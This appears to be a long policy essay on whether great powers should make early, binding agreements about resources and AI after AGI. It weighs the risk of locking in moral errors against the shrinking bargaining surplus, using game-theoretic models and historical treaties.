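In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker objects that people would have to make many of the irreversible decisions before the long reflection could begin. Removing the risk of nuclear war, for example, might require a world government or a single power that controls all nuclear weapons. Whether to create either is the kind of question the reflection is supposed to answer. The same is true of whether to enhance human intelligence so that people can reflect better, or to extend their lives so that they live to see the reflection end.

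A long delay in settling the galaxy might also be hard to sustain. Over 10,000 years, about 500 generations would have to give up things they wanted for the sake of people they would never meet. If the first group to settle the galaxy could claim most of it, each group would have a reason to leave early, and a stronger one if it expected others to leave. Stocker thinks only authoritarian institutions could stop them. This resembles a commitment race, with settling the galaxy in place of making a threat.

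Robin Hanson made a related criticism in October 2021, which *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes. He argued that many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to undo, and that preventing all such changes would take much more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war.

This is a good objection to stopping all change, but Ord wants to stop only actions that might turn out to be major, irreversible mistakes. One reader made a similar point to Hanson, suggesting that the reflection could allow changes that are very hard to reverse as long as they are reversible in principle. The answer was that reversibility depends on how much effort is acceptable. If any amount is, almost nothing except extinction is irreversible, and the rule forbids almost nothing. Someone would therefore have to decide how hard a change must be to undo before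 it counts as irreversible, and Ord's proposal doesn't settle that.

A shorter reflection would be easier to protect. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Soares (2022) wants AI developers to hand the largest questions to a process that allows for moral growth. He sees no value in delay for its own sake, and he thinks the process might be quick if AI systems or emulated human minds did much of the thinking. Stocker considers a computer that finishes the reflection in days, but points out that people could set themselves on a bad course while building it. Longer reflections also face a timing problem, because if advanced AI arrives within decades, the most important decisions may come long before anyone is secure enough to start reflecting.

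### Whether it would favour the status quo

Hanson also warns that people would get used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a broad consensus, a small group could use its veto to prolong the reflection forever, so a policy meant to prevent lock-in could itself cause lock-in.

Stocker suspects that the philosophers would be biased as well. Aristotle defended slavery in a society that depended on it. If people had reached the long reflection by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AI systems, its philosophers might likewise be reluctant to conclude that those systems had mattered morally.

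Neither criticism shows that acting early would be better. A government that signs a permanent treaty now has the same bias in favour of its own society and less time to notice it. But the criticisms do weaken the case for delay as a way of keeping options open, and the researcher Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, adds another objection. Leaving a decision to later generations works well if careful and compassionate people are in charge by then, but in that case most of the worst outcomes have already been avoided. Gloor expects most future suffering to come from events that become irreversible before such people gain control, and keeping the question open does little to prevent those events.

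### Whether people would agree in the end

MacAskill hoped that well-informed people with enough time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. Seven years later, in *Convergence and Compromise*, he and Moorhouse are much more doubtful. People with different values agree today on health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, someone who wants to maximize pleasure and someone who wants to satisfy people's preferences may want very different worlds.

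Reflection could also move people's moral views further apart. Two people who set off from the same place in slightly different directions will still be close together after 10 metres, but far apart after 100 miles. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that moral views are likely to diverge in this way if there is no objective moral truth, because people would then have little reason to settle on the same answer to every detailed question. If there is such a truth, it may strike most people as alien, and they may refuse to act on it or even to learn it.

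Drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Stocker adds that some good ways of life exclude each other. For example, nobody has managed to build a state on classical Greek and Roman ideals without breaking Christian moral rules, although the two traditions have influenced each other for two thousand years.

These are serious problems for anyone who expects the long reflection to give humanity a shared purpose. They weaken the second premise less, because it requires only that people would find some of their errors. A and B could keep disagreeing about the purpose of civilisation but both realise that a research ban was pointless.

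### Whether it is always bad to prevent correction

Williams's main example of a commitment to avoid is the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861 but the states never ratified. It would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and barred any later amendment on the subject. Southern states were seceding because they feared abolition, so the amendment might have prevented the Civil War. Williams thinks preventing the war would not have justified the amendment, and that even supporters of slavery should have seen that they might be wrong. With their treaty, A and B would likewise avoid a war now by giving up the power to change something later.

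He also criticises the amendment that introduced Prohibition. Congress could have proposed an amendment that let it ban alcohol by ordinary law. Instead the amendment itself contained the ban, so a later majority that had seen the results would still need a supermajority to end it. The country repealed the ban after 14 years, which it could not have done if the rule had been irrevocable.

But a society that can easily correct its mistakes can also easily make new ones. Linch (2019) summarized Williams's paper in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe (Summary)*, and in a comment two years later named this as a key disagreement with it. Linch is at least as worried about society doing horrifying new things in the name of good as about it being slow to improve.

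An invented example shows when this worry could justify a permanent rule. Suppose A and B are 80% sure that a clause is right. Suppose also that keeping a bad clause would do as much harm as losing a good one, and that later generations would have a 60% chance of repealing the clause if it were wrong. Making it permanent then gives up a 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% chance of a useful correction. This is justified only if the chance that later generations would repeal the clause if it were right is more than 15%, since 0.8 × 0.15 is also 12%. If A and B were 99% sure, the threshold would be about 0.6%. So a permanent rule makes the most sense for the few things that people are almost certain about and have some reason to think their successors will abandon.

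### Ulysses and the people who write constitutions

The standard example of binding oneself for good reason is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering his ship onto the rocks. He had his crew tie him to the mast and block their own ears with wax. The political theorist Jon Elster based a general account of self-binding on this story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), arguing that a person who foresees a moment of weakness can act rationally by removing some of their own choices beforehand.

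Ulysses knew exactly what would tempt him and when the temptation would end. His crew untied him once the ship had passed the island, and by then he agreed that the ropes had been a good idea. A and B know much less about what their successors will want. If those successors demand a change, they may be giving in to temptation or they may have learned something, and a permanent treaty would block the change in both cases.

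In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster argued that constitution-makers often want to bind other people. He had come to doubt the common view that a constitution is a society's way of binding itself. A majority may use a constitution to constrain its opponents or later majorities. A government that installs an AI system to punish its own country for breaking a treaty likewise binds the opposition, its successors and citizens not yet born.

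Thomas Jefferson and James Madison had argued about this in letters two centuries earlier. In September 1789 Jefferson wrote that the earth belongs to the living and that one generation has no right to bind the next. He calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any time would be dead about 19 years later, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time. He didn't think a power of repeal was enough, because factions and badly designed legislatures could prevent a majority from using it.

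Madison replied in February 1790 that regular expiry would lead to gaps in government, bitter struggles between factions and uncertainty over property. He added that the living may have obligations in return for what earlier generations did for them, such as repaying the debts of a war that won their independence. He also argued that leaving a law in place can be taken as tacit consent.

Madison's practical objections are strong, and few countries have followed Jefferson's plan. Elkins and colleagues found that half of all national constitutions end by age 18, though usually not in the orderly way Jefferson had in mind. But tacit consent can justify an old law only if people are able to repeal it. If the citizens of A and B can't end the treaty, their silence doesn't show that they accept it. Madison's reply is therefore a good defence of durable laws, but not of irrevocable ones.

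### Clauses that nobody may amend

Some constitutions contain permanent clauses meant to prevent a worse kind of lock-in. Germany's Weimar constitution allowed a two-thirds majority in parliament to change anything. In March 1933, with the Communist deputies kept out, parliament used that power to pass the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws on its own, even laws that departed from the constitution. In response, Article 79(3) of the 1949 Basic Law forbids any amendment that affects the principles of human dignity and democracy, the division of the country into states, or the states' role in making laws.

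Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law comes closer to the case of Ulysses, because its drafters had seen the weakness they were guarding against. The Corwin Amendment would have put slavery beyond the reach of later amendments, while Article 79(3) mostly gives that protection to the conditions that let people notice a mistake and vote to correct it. It also protects the federal states, which is harder to justify in this way, since a democracy can work well without them. Article 146 allows the German people to replace the Basic Law with a new constitution, although lawyers disagree about whether Article 79(3) would limit them.

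If AI systems enforced a clause like this, a good one would become much more valuable and a badly worded one much more dangerous.

Ord discusses the same tension in *The Precipice*. People may have to close off a few options, such as deliberately causing human extinction, to keep most others open. He would prefer to make those few very hard to choose rather than impossible, in case people later find a good reason to choose them. The choice is harder for people whose main concern is suffering. One reader of Soares's essay pointed out that if future people are free to choose their own values, they are also free to allow torture. The reader dreaded being offered a button that would end all suffering but also permanently fix one person's opinions about the good life.

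### Bad luck and bad judgement

People will regret many sensible agreements, and the argument from moral error doesn't apply to those. Suppose a woman pays $300 to insure a $200,000 house for a year, correctly believing the chance of a fire is 1 in 1,000. If there is no fire, she has lost $300, but she made no mistake. If the real chance was 1 in 100,000 and she could easily have found this out, the policy was a bad deal when she signed it, even if the house then burned down.

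Forethought's essay on early agreements draws this distinction. It presents the second kind of regret as the main concern about such agreements, in which people become wise enough to see that their reasoning was poor, however things turned out. For example, someone might sell their claim to future resources because they can't imagine wanting more than they have now, and later think of many uses for those resources. Societies stop children from signing long employment contracts or getting tattoos for a similar reason.

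A treaty can turn out badly through bad luck, as when B signs it and later learns that it would have won the race. The cause can also be bad judgement, as when the treaty gives no protection to digital minds because its drafters never asked whether such minds could suffer. The two can be hard to tell apart afterwards, because a party that has lost from a deal has an incentive to claim that it never understood the terms.

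It seems unfair to blame anyone for missing a surprise that was impossible to foresee. But people can foresee that there will be surprises, so a permanent treaty that makes no allowance for them may be a mistake from the start.

### Russia's privatisation vouchers

In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers that represented a share of the national wealth. According to Forethought, most people were struggling with hyperinflation and had little experience of shares, and they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. A small number of insiders ended up with much of the wealth.

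Many of the sellers probably didn't understand what they were giving up. But even a family that understood could have had good reason to sell if it needed food, and a small shareholder might have had little power to stop managers from stripping a company of its assets. Apart from the vouchers, the government began in 1995 to hand large stakes in oil and metals companies to well-connected banks in return for loans, and these deals did much to create the country's richest business owners.

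Russia's voucher sales are better evidence that an equal distribution can quickly become unequal than that ignorance was the cause. If need caused many of the sales, explaining the vouchers better would not have prevented those sales. The consequences of selling too early could be worse after AGI. A Russian who sold a voucher too cheaply could still earn a living, but if AI systems do most work, people who sell their claims too early may have no way to earn the money back.

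### People and minds with no say

The basic argument for letting people make binding agreements is that all the parties expect to gain and nobody else is hurt. But agreements often do hurt others. If countries A and B agree to split the resources of space between them, they are giving themselves something that every other country could also claim. Those countries will have no part in the talks, and an AI-controlled force strong enough to hold A and B to the treaty could easily impose it on everyone else.

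Later generations can't consent to anything people do now, including doing nothing, so their lack of consent can't by itself rule out a treaty. Their power to change what they inherit matters more. A debt or a badly planned city limits their choices, but they can pay off the debt and rebuild the city.

Some of those affected by a binding decision may never be able to object. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that much past moral progress happened because oppressed groups protested, went on strike and persuaded others. People kill about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't do any of this. Future developers could create digital minds that never complain and even enjoy serving people, and it might still be wrong to treat them that way. People would then lack the usual means of discovering a moral error, so a long period without complaints would be no evidence that a treaty was harmless.

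The Corwin Amendment shows how an agreement can look acceptable because the people it harms most have no part in it. One group of free citizens offered it to another, and the roughly four million people held in slavery had no say. A and B's treaty could repeat this mistake with the AI systems that enforce it. If those systems turn out to have interests of their own, the treaty will have bound them to a single task for as long as it lasts, and their makers will have designed them to want nothing else.

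## Why some agreements may have to be made early

Waiting would give A and B time to find the mistakes in their treaty, but by then one of them may no longer want to sign it. Insurance has the same problem. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract before they know whether lightning will strike the house, but not after it has struck. In Forethought's essay on early agreements, Fin Moorhouse argues that some deals about the world after AGI can also benefit both sides only before they know the outcome, so people will have to make them early or not at all.

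### Deals over shares, totals and moral questions

Moorhouse describes three kinds of deal. In one, a deal over shares, parties who don't know which of them will come out ahead agree to divide the total whatever the outcome. His main example is a deal between great powers.

People can also make deals about how large the total will be. Suppose two people will each own 100 units of resources if governments sell rights to the sun's energy, and 10 units if they don't, and that both outcomes are equally likely. One person is cautious and values this gamble at 31.6 guaranteed units. The other cares only about the average, which is 55. The cautious person promises to hand over 30 units if the total is large, in return for 8 if it is small. The cautious person now values their own prospects at 35.5 guaranteed units, and the other's average rises to 66.

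The third kind of deal depends on the answer to a moral question. Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain moral view is correct, in which case resources would do 100 times as much good. Ben values resources equally either way. Each will have 50 units. They agree that Ben will give Ava all 50 of his if the view proves correct, and that she will give him 6 of hers if it doesn't. The number of units Ben can expect to have rises from 50 to 50.4, and the good that Ava expects to do rises from 545 to about 1,040. By trading with many people, Ava could bet everything on the view being correct, but this would increase her expected impact at most tenfold, however much more good she thought resources would do in that case.

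Ava and Ben also need an arbiter to rule on the moral question. If people never converge on an answer, as Moorhouse and MacAskill fear, the result may depend more on which arbiter Ava and Ben chose than on which of them was right.

Private deals like these also depend on how governments distribute new resources. If governments auction them, as the United States does with radio spectrum, people can stake money they already have. If every citizen gets an equal claim, most wealth will arrive as a windfall, and common-law courts generally don't enforce promises of income from a contract that doesn't exist yet. If nobody can own the resources, people can trade only political influence over their use.

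### Two great powers at even odds

In Moorhouse's model, the United States and China are competing for a decisive strategic advantage. Without a deal, the winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both have logarithmic utility, so every tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to them, whether from 1 unit to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000. On this scale, 10,000 units have a value of 4 and 1 unit has a value of 0.

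At even odds, the race has an expected value of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Each side should therefore prefer any guaranteed share above 100. Together they need only 200 of the 10,000 units, which leaves a surplus of 9,800 to bargain over. If one side's chance of winning is p, the surplus is

S(p) = 10,000 − 10⁴ᵖ − 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾,

where the last two terms are the least that each side would accept.

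| Odds | Leader's minimum | Trailing side's minimum | Surplus | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 98.0% |
| 90:10 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 60.2% |
| 99:1 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 8.8% |

Unless one side is certain to win, some deal is better for both sides than racing. Both would accept an even split until one side has more than about a 92% chance of winning. With a 99% chance, the leader would insist on at least 91% of everything.

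### The price of waiting

Suppose A and B have even odds today and know that the odds will be 90:10 next year, but don't know which of them will be favoured. If they wait, the surplus falls from 9,800 to 6,016 units. By this measure, waiting is better only if it would prevent mistakes with an expected loss of more than 3,784 units.

The surplus shrinks on average, whatever the starting odds. Neither side can predict which way the odds will move, because if both expected A's chance to rise from 80% to 85%, they would already put it at 85%. The surplus is a concave function of the odds, so a move toward more lopsided odds lowers it by more than an equal move toward even odds raises it. At 80:20 the surplus is 8,409. If the odds are equally likely to move to 70:30 or 90:10, it will rise to 9,353 or fall to 6,016, for an average of 7,685.

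The leader, A, may still want to wait. Suppose each side always gets its minimum plus half the surplus. At 80:20, A would get about 5,789 units now and B 4,211. Waiting is worth as much to A as a guaranteed 6,091 units or so, and to B as much as 3,759. But B can offer A 6,100 to sign today and keep 3,900, which is better for both than waiting. Moorhouse concludes that in theory both sides should always prefer an early deal.

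However, the fall in the surplus overstates what A and B lose by waiting. When the odds move from even to 90:10, the surplus falls mainly because the leader can insist on more, and there are still 10,000 units to share. Under the same rule for dividing them, the leader would get 6,989 and the other side 3,011. Neither knows today which it will be, so each values that prospect the same as a guaranteed 4,587 units. Signing now would give each 5,000, so each loses only about 8% by waiting. If they wait until the odds are 99:1, the prospect is worth about 2,050 units to each, a loss of almost 60%.

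A short delay therefore does little harm if a deal is sure to follow. Suppose a treaty signed today has a 20% chance of containing a flaw that would halve its value to both sides, and that a year's delay would certainly reveal it. Signing now is worth 4,353 to each side and waiting is worth 4,587, so they should wait. But if talks have a 10% chance of failing next year, in which case the race goes ahead, waiting is worth only about 3,130. In this example, waiting is better only if the chance of failure is below about 1.4%.

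### How much depends on the assumptions

The threshold is this low partly because losing is so bad in this model. If the loser kept 1,000 units instead of 1, the surplus at even odds would be 3,675 instead of 9,800. If both sides cared only about the average outcome, there would be no surplus.

Some agents might even prefer the gamble. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines one that wants to build a single happy mind and values it by the square of its size. It would prefer an even chance of getting all the matter within reach to a guaranteed half, because half the matter gives only a quarter of the value. He thinks such agents are rare. But a ruler who cares mainly about dominating a rival may also see little value in an even split, and people often become less willing to compromise when offered money for something they hold sacred.

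The two sides can reach a deal even if they disagree about the odds. If each thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, each will insist on at least 3,981 units, and both can get that from a total of 10,000. An even split fails only if one of them is more than about 92% confident of winning.

They may also disagree about how the odds will change. According to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026), China is closing the gap in advanced models and adding electricity capacity much faster than the United States. If China agreed to a slowdown now, it would be accepting a limit on its progress just as these advantages become clearer. In the United States, Anthropic has argued that tighter controls on chips and on copying models could "lock in a 12-24 month lead", and that this lead would also help efforts to engage Chinese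 experts on safety. So each side may expect to bargain from a stronger position later.

In the model, today's odds already include any improvement that both sides can foresee. China could therefore ask for a larger share instead of refusing a deal, as long as the United States accepted its forecast. A slowdown leaves less room to ask for more because it tends to preserve the current ranking. Holding out can also go wrong. Tomasik's example is Groupon, which turned down a $5.75 billion offer from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012.

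The total isn't fixed, but this mostly strengthens the case for a deal. If enforcement used up half of all resources, A and B would still get 2,500 each, compared with 100 from a race. They may also want different things. Tomasik imagines people who want to preserve nature competing with people who want to end the suffering of wild animals. Each side has an even chance of getting everything it wants, and values that chance at 50 out of 100. If they agreed to remove only the animals that the first group cares about least, each might get 60.

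Enforcement is a more serious difficulty, because whoever pulls ahead could double its share by breaking the deal. Suppose that A stops racing once it signs, and that its chance of winning would fall from 50% to 10% if B secretly kept racing. A should then sign only if it thinks B is at least about 49% likely to keep its word. AI systems that enforce the terms could make B more likely to comply, but nobody will have tested them much when the deal is most valuable. A short-term agreement would be easier to enforce, but the stronger side could dictate the terms of renewal, so both sides would have a reason to race before it expired.

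The model also assumes that A and B know what they want. If they are making the kinds of moral error Williams worries about, the surplus measures only what they think they will gain. A treaty that divided resources but let each side decide later how to use its share would leave more room to correct such errors than one that also locked in values. This makes agreements that only divide resources safer than they first appear, unless the division itself is a mistake.

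Even without a treaty, an updateless agent would share after winning if a policy of sharing had looked best before the race. But the loser would be relying on its rival to reason this way, and would have no remedy if it didn't.

### If nobody signs

Refusing to sign a treaty may also lead to lock-in. If A wins the race outright, its rulers could impose their own values permanently, with no treaty to restrain them. A and B therefore have to compare the lock-in that a treaty would cause with the lock-in that might follow without one.

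Moorhouse thinks sharing power would probably lead to a better future. If one autocrat ruled everything, people would have nowhere else to go. If there were even two systems, people could compare the results, and groups with different values could trade. Someone who is unsure which values are right also has a reason not to stake the whole future on one set.

This argument is weaker if both powers are autocracies that don't let people leave. Two powers with different values can also each threaten what the other cares about, whereas a single ruler has no rival to threaten. And if neither power was ever likely to overpower the other, a permanent treaty could cause a lock-in that would not otherwise have happened.

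The race is dangerous even if nobody finishes it, because a power that falls behind has the same motive to attack as the declining state in the earlier example. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI suggests that both powers would probably do better to call off the race and obtain transformative AI at the same time, which would preserve the existing balance of power.

### Agreeing not to race

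*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a different case for cooperation. It starts from two assumptions behind the argument for racing: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. It argues that if both are true, racing defeats its own purpose.

A state would have to get past three dangers to benefit from winning a race to superintelligence. Its rivals might attack first, because superintelligence could destroy their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Better secrecy would not necessarily help, since a rival that can't keep up through spying has more reason to use force. The state might also lose control of the system, and the very fast progress needed for a decisive lead would leave little time to develop safeguards. Even if the state kept control, the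 system would give a few people enormous power at home, which could end the liberal democracy that an American project was supposed to defend.

Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each side would rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival has more than a one in nine chance of doing the same.

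Fear of a rival can still push a state into racing. In one example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence. It considers that outcome as bad as losing control, so it races. If inspections could reduce the 20% to below 10%, the United States would do better to hold back.

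Katzke and Futerman's model differs from Moorhouse's mainly in how much winning the race is worth. In Moorhouse's model the winner gets everything, so a treaty has to restrain a side that would gain by cheating. Katzke and Futerman treat winning as much worse than mutual restraint, so reliable inspection might be enough to sustain a treaty. Governments that dismiss the three dangers will probably see the race as Moorhouse models it. Even if two governments shared the technology, each could use it to concentrate power at home.

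### Pressing a rival to cooperate

Suppose A sees that a deal would benefit both sides, but B doesn't. Eric Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation* proposes that A pressure B to accept it. He assigns a payoff of 95 to each side if both build mainly defensive forces that the other can inspect. If one side dominates, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. He thinks states don't pursue the defensive outcome because they believe it is technically impossible, and because their armed forces are organised around winning.

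By these numbers, a side with a 90% chance of winning expects 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 from trying to dominate, which is less than the 95 it would get from cooperating. Cooperation remains the better choice until its chance of winning exceeds 97.5%. If Drexler is right, there may be more time to reach an agreement than Moorhouse's model implies. But this depends on whether AI can make defence reliably stronger than attack, which nobody has shown, and on how much rulers value victory for its own sake. Drexler notes that the small gap between 95 and 100 may understate the joy of crushing an enemy.

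He would rely mainly on warnings, in Schelling's sense. A would point out that an uncontrolled race could destroy both countries, which is true whether or not A makes any demand. These warnings would also help officials in B who already favour cooperation. But he accepts that governments could also make threats, and suggests that if B understands the offer and still refuses, A could reasonably suspect hostile intent and build up its forces.

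That last step is risky. B may understand the proposal and still doubt that the defences would work, or believe that A has designed the inspections to favour itself. If A then arms itself further, B may see the offer as extortion, even if A sincerely believes it would benefit both sides.

### Countries left out of the deal

A deal between two great powers to divide the future would exclude almost everyone. Moorhouse compares early agreements to choosing a society's rules from behind a veil of ignorance, where everyone has a reason to make the rules fair because nobody knows what position they will hold. A and B may be in a similar situation toward each other. But Kenya and Canada already know they won't win the race, so A and B's uncertainty about which of them will win gives neither a selfish reason to protect those countries. Tomasik accepts that such bargains reflect power, however unfair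 that seems.

The United States and China have not proposed any such division of future resources. Before their November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected their dialogue on "superintelligence" to cover testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the summit, he said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

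Other countries already object that the United States and China are settling matters without them. In September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union called for common standards, mandatory testing and a possible UN body to verify compliance. Neither the United States nor China signed, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026). Agreements meant to protect everyone can raise the same problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research. Other countries might be safer, but they would have to live with limits set mostly by two governments.

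Middle powers have some leverage while the US and China compete. Another Forethought essay suggests that they could support US foreign policy in return for access to advanced AI, or threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. A binding US–China deal could remove much of this leverage, because neither country would need to compete for allies.

If A and B signed early, they could include other countries and still do much better than by racing. At even odds, they could give half of the 10,000 units to the rest of the world and keep 2,500 each, which is 25 times what the race is worth to either of them. At 99:1, the leader would insist on at least 9,120 units, leaving less than 9% for everyone else.

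## Safeguards against premature entrenchment

A and B could choose something between a permanent treaty and no treaty. They could sign early, while neither knows who will win the race, and limit how long the treaty lasts, how much it covers, or how firmly it binds them. Each of these safeguards reduces the harm from mistakes but also gives the other side a reason to doubt the promise.

### Agreements that expire

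A sunset clause ends a law or agreement on a set date unless the parties renew it. Forethought suggests a staged version for two great powers. Their first agreement would cover only resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, and they would promise to negotiate over the rest near the end of that period. This would let them avoid relying on advice from AI systems they may not fully trust to divide things whose value nobody yet understands.

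Sunset clauses are common in ordinary treaties. In *The Continent of International Law*, Barbara Koremenos (2020) reports that the typical agreement in a random sample has a finite duration. Just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80% of the economic ones end on a set date. Of all the agreements in the sample, 70% let a party withdraw, and 19% have an escape clause, which lets a party suspend some of its duties in special circumstances.

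A government that fears an agreement will turn out badly may not sign it unless it can reopen the terms later, so an end date can help secure an agreement even though a permanent promise looks more credible. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, found that states choose finite durations more often when they face more uncertainty and dislike risk more, and less often when such clauses are burdensome. On that reasoning, an AI treaty is a strong candidate for an end date.

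Temporary agreements also seem quicker to reach. According to *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014), agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those with one. The end date may not be the cause, because difficult subjects could lead to both long talks and permanent terms. But if an end date does shorten talks, that matters for a deal both sides want only while the race is undecided.

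### Whether anyone uses the deadline

An end date corrects mistakes only if people use it to reconsider. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It kept extending the other two, one of which officials were secretly using to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress ended that practice only in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it. The provision was due to expire again that year, which helped critics because the government would lose the power altogether if Congress did nothing.

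Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act of 1974 needed renewal every six months, and later every year. Parliament renewed or re-enacted it for a quarter of a century and then replaced it with a permanent law.

These are prominent cases, not a representative sample, so they can't show how often renewal is a formality. They do suggest that a deadline achieves little unless reviewers learn something new. A and B would therefore need a full record of what their enforcing systems had done, including the cases those systems found hard to judge.

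A deadline can also end an agreement that was worth keeping. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The two governments extended it shortly before it ran out, but Russia later suspended its participation (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*), and the treaty has now expired.

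### A treaty that ends in year 20

An approaching end date can restart the race that a treaty was meant to stop. Suppose A and B agree to share resources equally for 20 years and then negotiate how to divide everything after that, which is worth 100 in total. If they are equally strong in year 20, each gets 50. If only one of them has built up its forces, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Building up reduces a side's payoff by 10. The table lists A's payoff first.

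| | B holds back | B builds up |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 50, 50 | 20, 70 |
| **A builds up** | 70, 20 | 40, 40 |

Whatever B does, A gains 20 by building up, and the same is true for B. Both therefore build up and get 40 each.

The treaty could forbid this, but the ban may not last the full term. Suppose a 20-year treaty ends at once if either side breaks it, and each remaining year is worth 4 to each side. In year 10, A would gain 20 by breaking the treaty but lose 40, so A complies. After year 15, A would lose less than 20, so it would gain overall by breaking the treaty. B can work this out too, and may break the treaty a little earlier to get ahead. The treaty may then hold for 15 years or fewer.

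An AI enforcer could prevent open breaches until the last day, but it could hardly stop A from training engineers, building power stations and drawing up plans. Finke points out that AI developers who expected a ban to lapse could likewise spend its final years preparing to resume development.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size and number of warships, shows the value and the weakness of a temporary deal. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended in December 1936. In those two years, Japanese designers worked on battleships nearly twice as heavy as the treaty allowed. Even so, the treaty held back a battleship race for more than a decade, and Finke considers it a relative success.

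In the example, A and B race because the stronger side will get better terms in year 20. They could avoid this by fixing the division of resources permanently and letting only the other rules, such as limits on particular technologies, expire. Neither would then gain a larger share by becoming stronger, as long as the division could still be enforced. But they would have to be confident that the division was right.

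### Reviewing a treaty without ending it

Another option is for a treaty to continue unless the parties agree to change it. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 has no end date, but it allowed any of its main parties to call a review conference after 30 years in force. Forethought says that the signatories included this clause partly because they didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be, and that the clause arguably made the treaty possible.

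The 30 years ended in 1991, and no country has called the conference. That year the parties instead signed a protocol that bans mining and can itself be reviewed from 2048. So the review date didn't set off a race. However, Antarctica's minerals are expensive to extract and wouldn't let a country overpower a rival, so the temptation to race was much weaker than it would be with advanced AI.

If A and B's treaty continued by default, building up would no longer improve either side's terms in year 20. But a side that benefited from a bad clause could keep it forever by refusing to change it, whereas under expiry either side could end the treaty by refusing to renew it.

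### The price of a way out

A withdrawal clause lets one party leave without the other's consent. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) gives two reasons why such a clause may encourage countries to join an agreement. The clause insures them against a change in circumstances or the departure of other members, and a long notice period protects them from a partner who leaves suddenly.

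A notice period also gives a country time to reconsider. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement on climate change. The agreement allowed no withdrawal in its first three years and then required a year's notice, so the country remained a member until 4 November 2020, the day after the next presidential election. The new president rejoined, and the United States was out for only 107 days (Huikuri, 2023).

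A four-year delay would matter more for AI than it does for the climate. Finke proposes four months' notice for withdrawing from an AI treaty, because companies have built a frontier data centre in about that time. If a country outside the treaty started building one, members would need to be able to leave quickly enough to stay ahead. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements. But a member that wanted to race could also leave at four months' notice.

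The earlier example of a declining and a rising state shows how much an exit can weaken a promise. The declining state could expect 150 from attacking now and 160 from peace, if the rising state kept its promise to accept only 20 next year. If the rising state instead withdrew before next year and demanded at least 60, the declining state would get at most 80 this year and 40 next year, a total of 120. It does better by attacking now if it thinks the chance of withdrawal is above 25%. An exit can therefore cause a war even if the rising state never means to use it, if the declining state doubts its intentions.

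### Limiting how much anyone can pledge

A society could limit how much people can lose by a deal instead of how long the deal lasts. Forethought suggests a rule that nobody may stake more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. Under this rule, the Russians who sold their privatisation vouchers for trivial sums would have kept 90% of their claims. But a family that sold its vouchers to buy food could have bought less.

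A cap sacrifices surprisingly little of a deal's value when the deal's purpose is to avoid losing everything. In the earlier model of two great powers at even odds, each side valued racing the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split gave each 5,000. Suppose each may promise the other only 10% of whatever it ends up with. The winner then keeps about 9,000 units and the loser gets about 1,000. Each side values that prospect the same as a guaranteed 3,000 or so, so the capped deal preserves more than half of the gain from an even split.

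A cap does more damage to deals that concentrate resources where someone thinks they matter most. Ava, for example, wanted all 50 of Ben's units if a certain moral view proved correct. A 10% cap would let her buy only 5, so she would lose nine tenths of her gain.

People could evade a cap by pledging 10% to each of several buyers, so someone would have to keep a register of pledges. They could also promise votes or labour instead of resources. One rich buyer could still acquire a tenth of everyone's claims. A limit on how much anyone can own, which Forethought also mentions, would prevent that, but the largest owners would have the most reason and the most power to oppose it.

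### Tests of understanding and limits on subject matter

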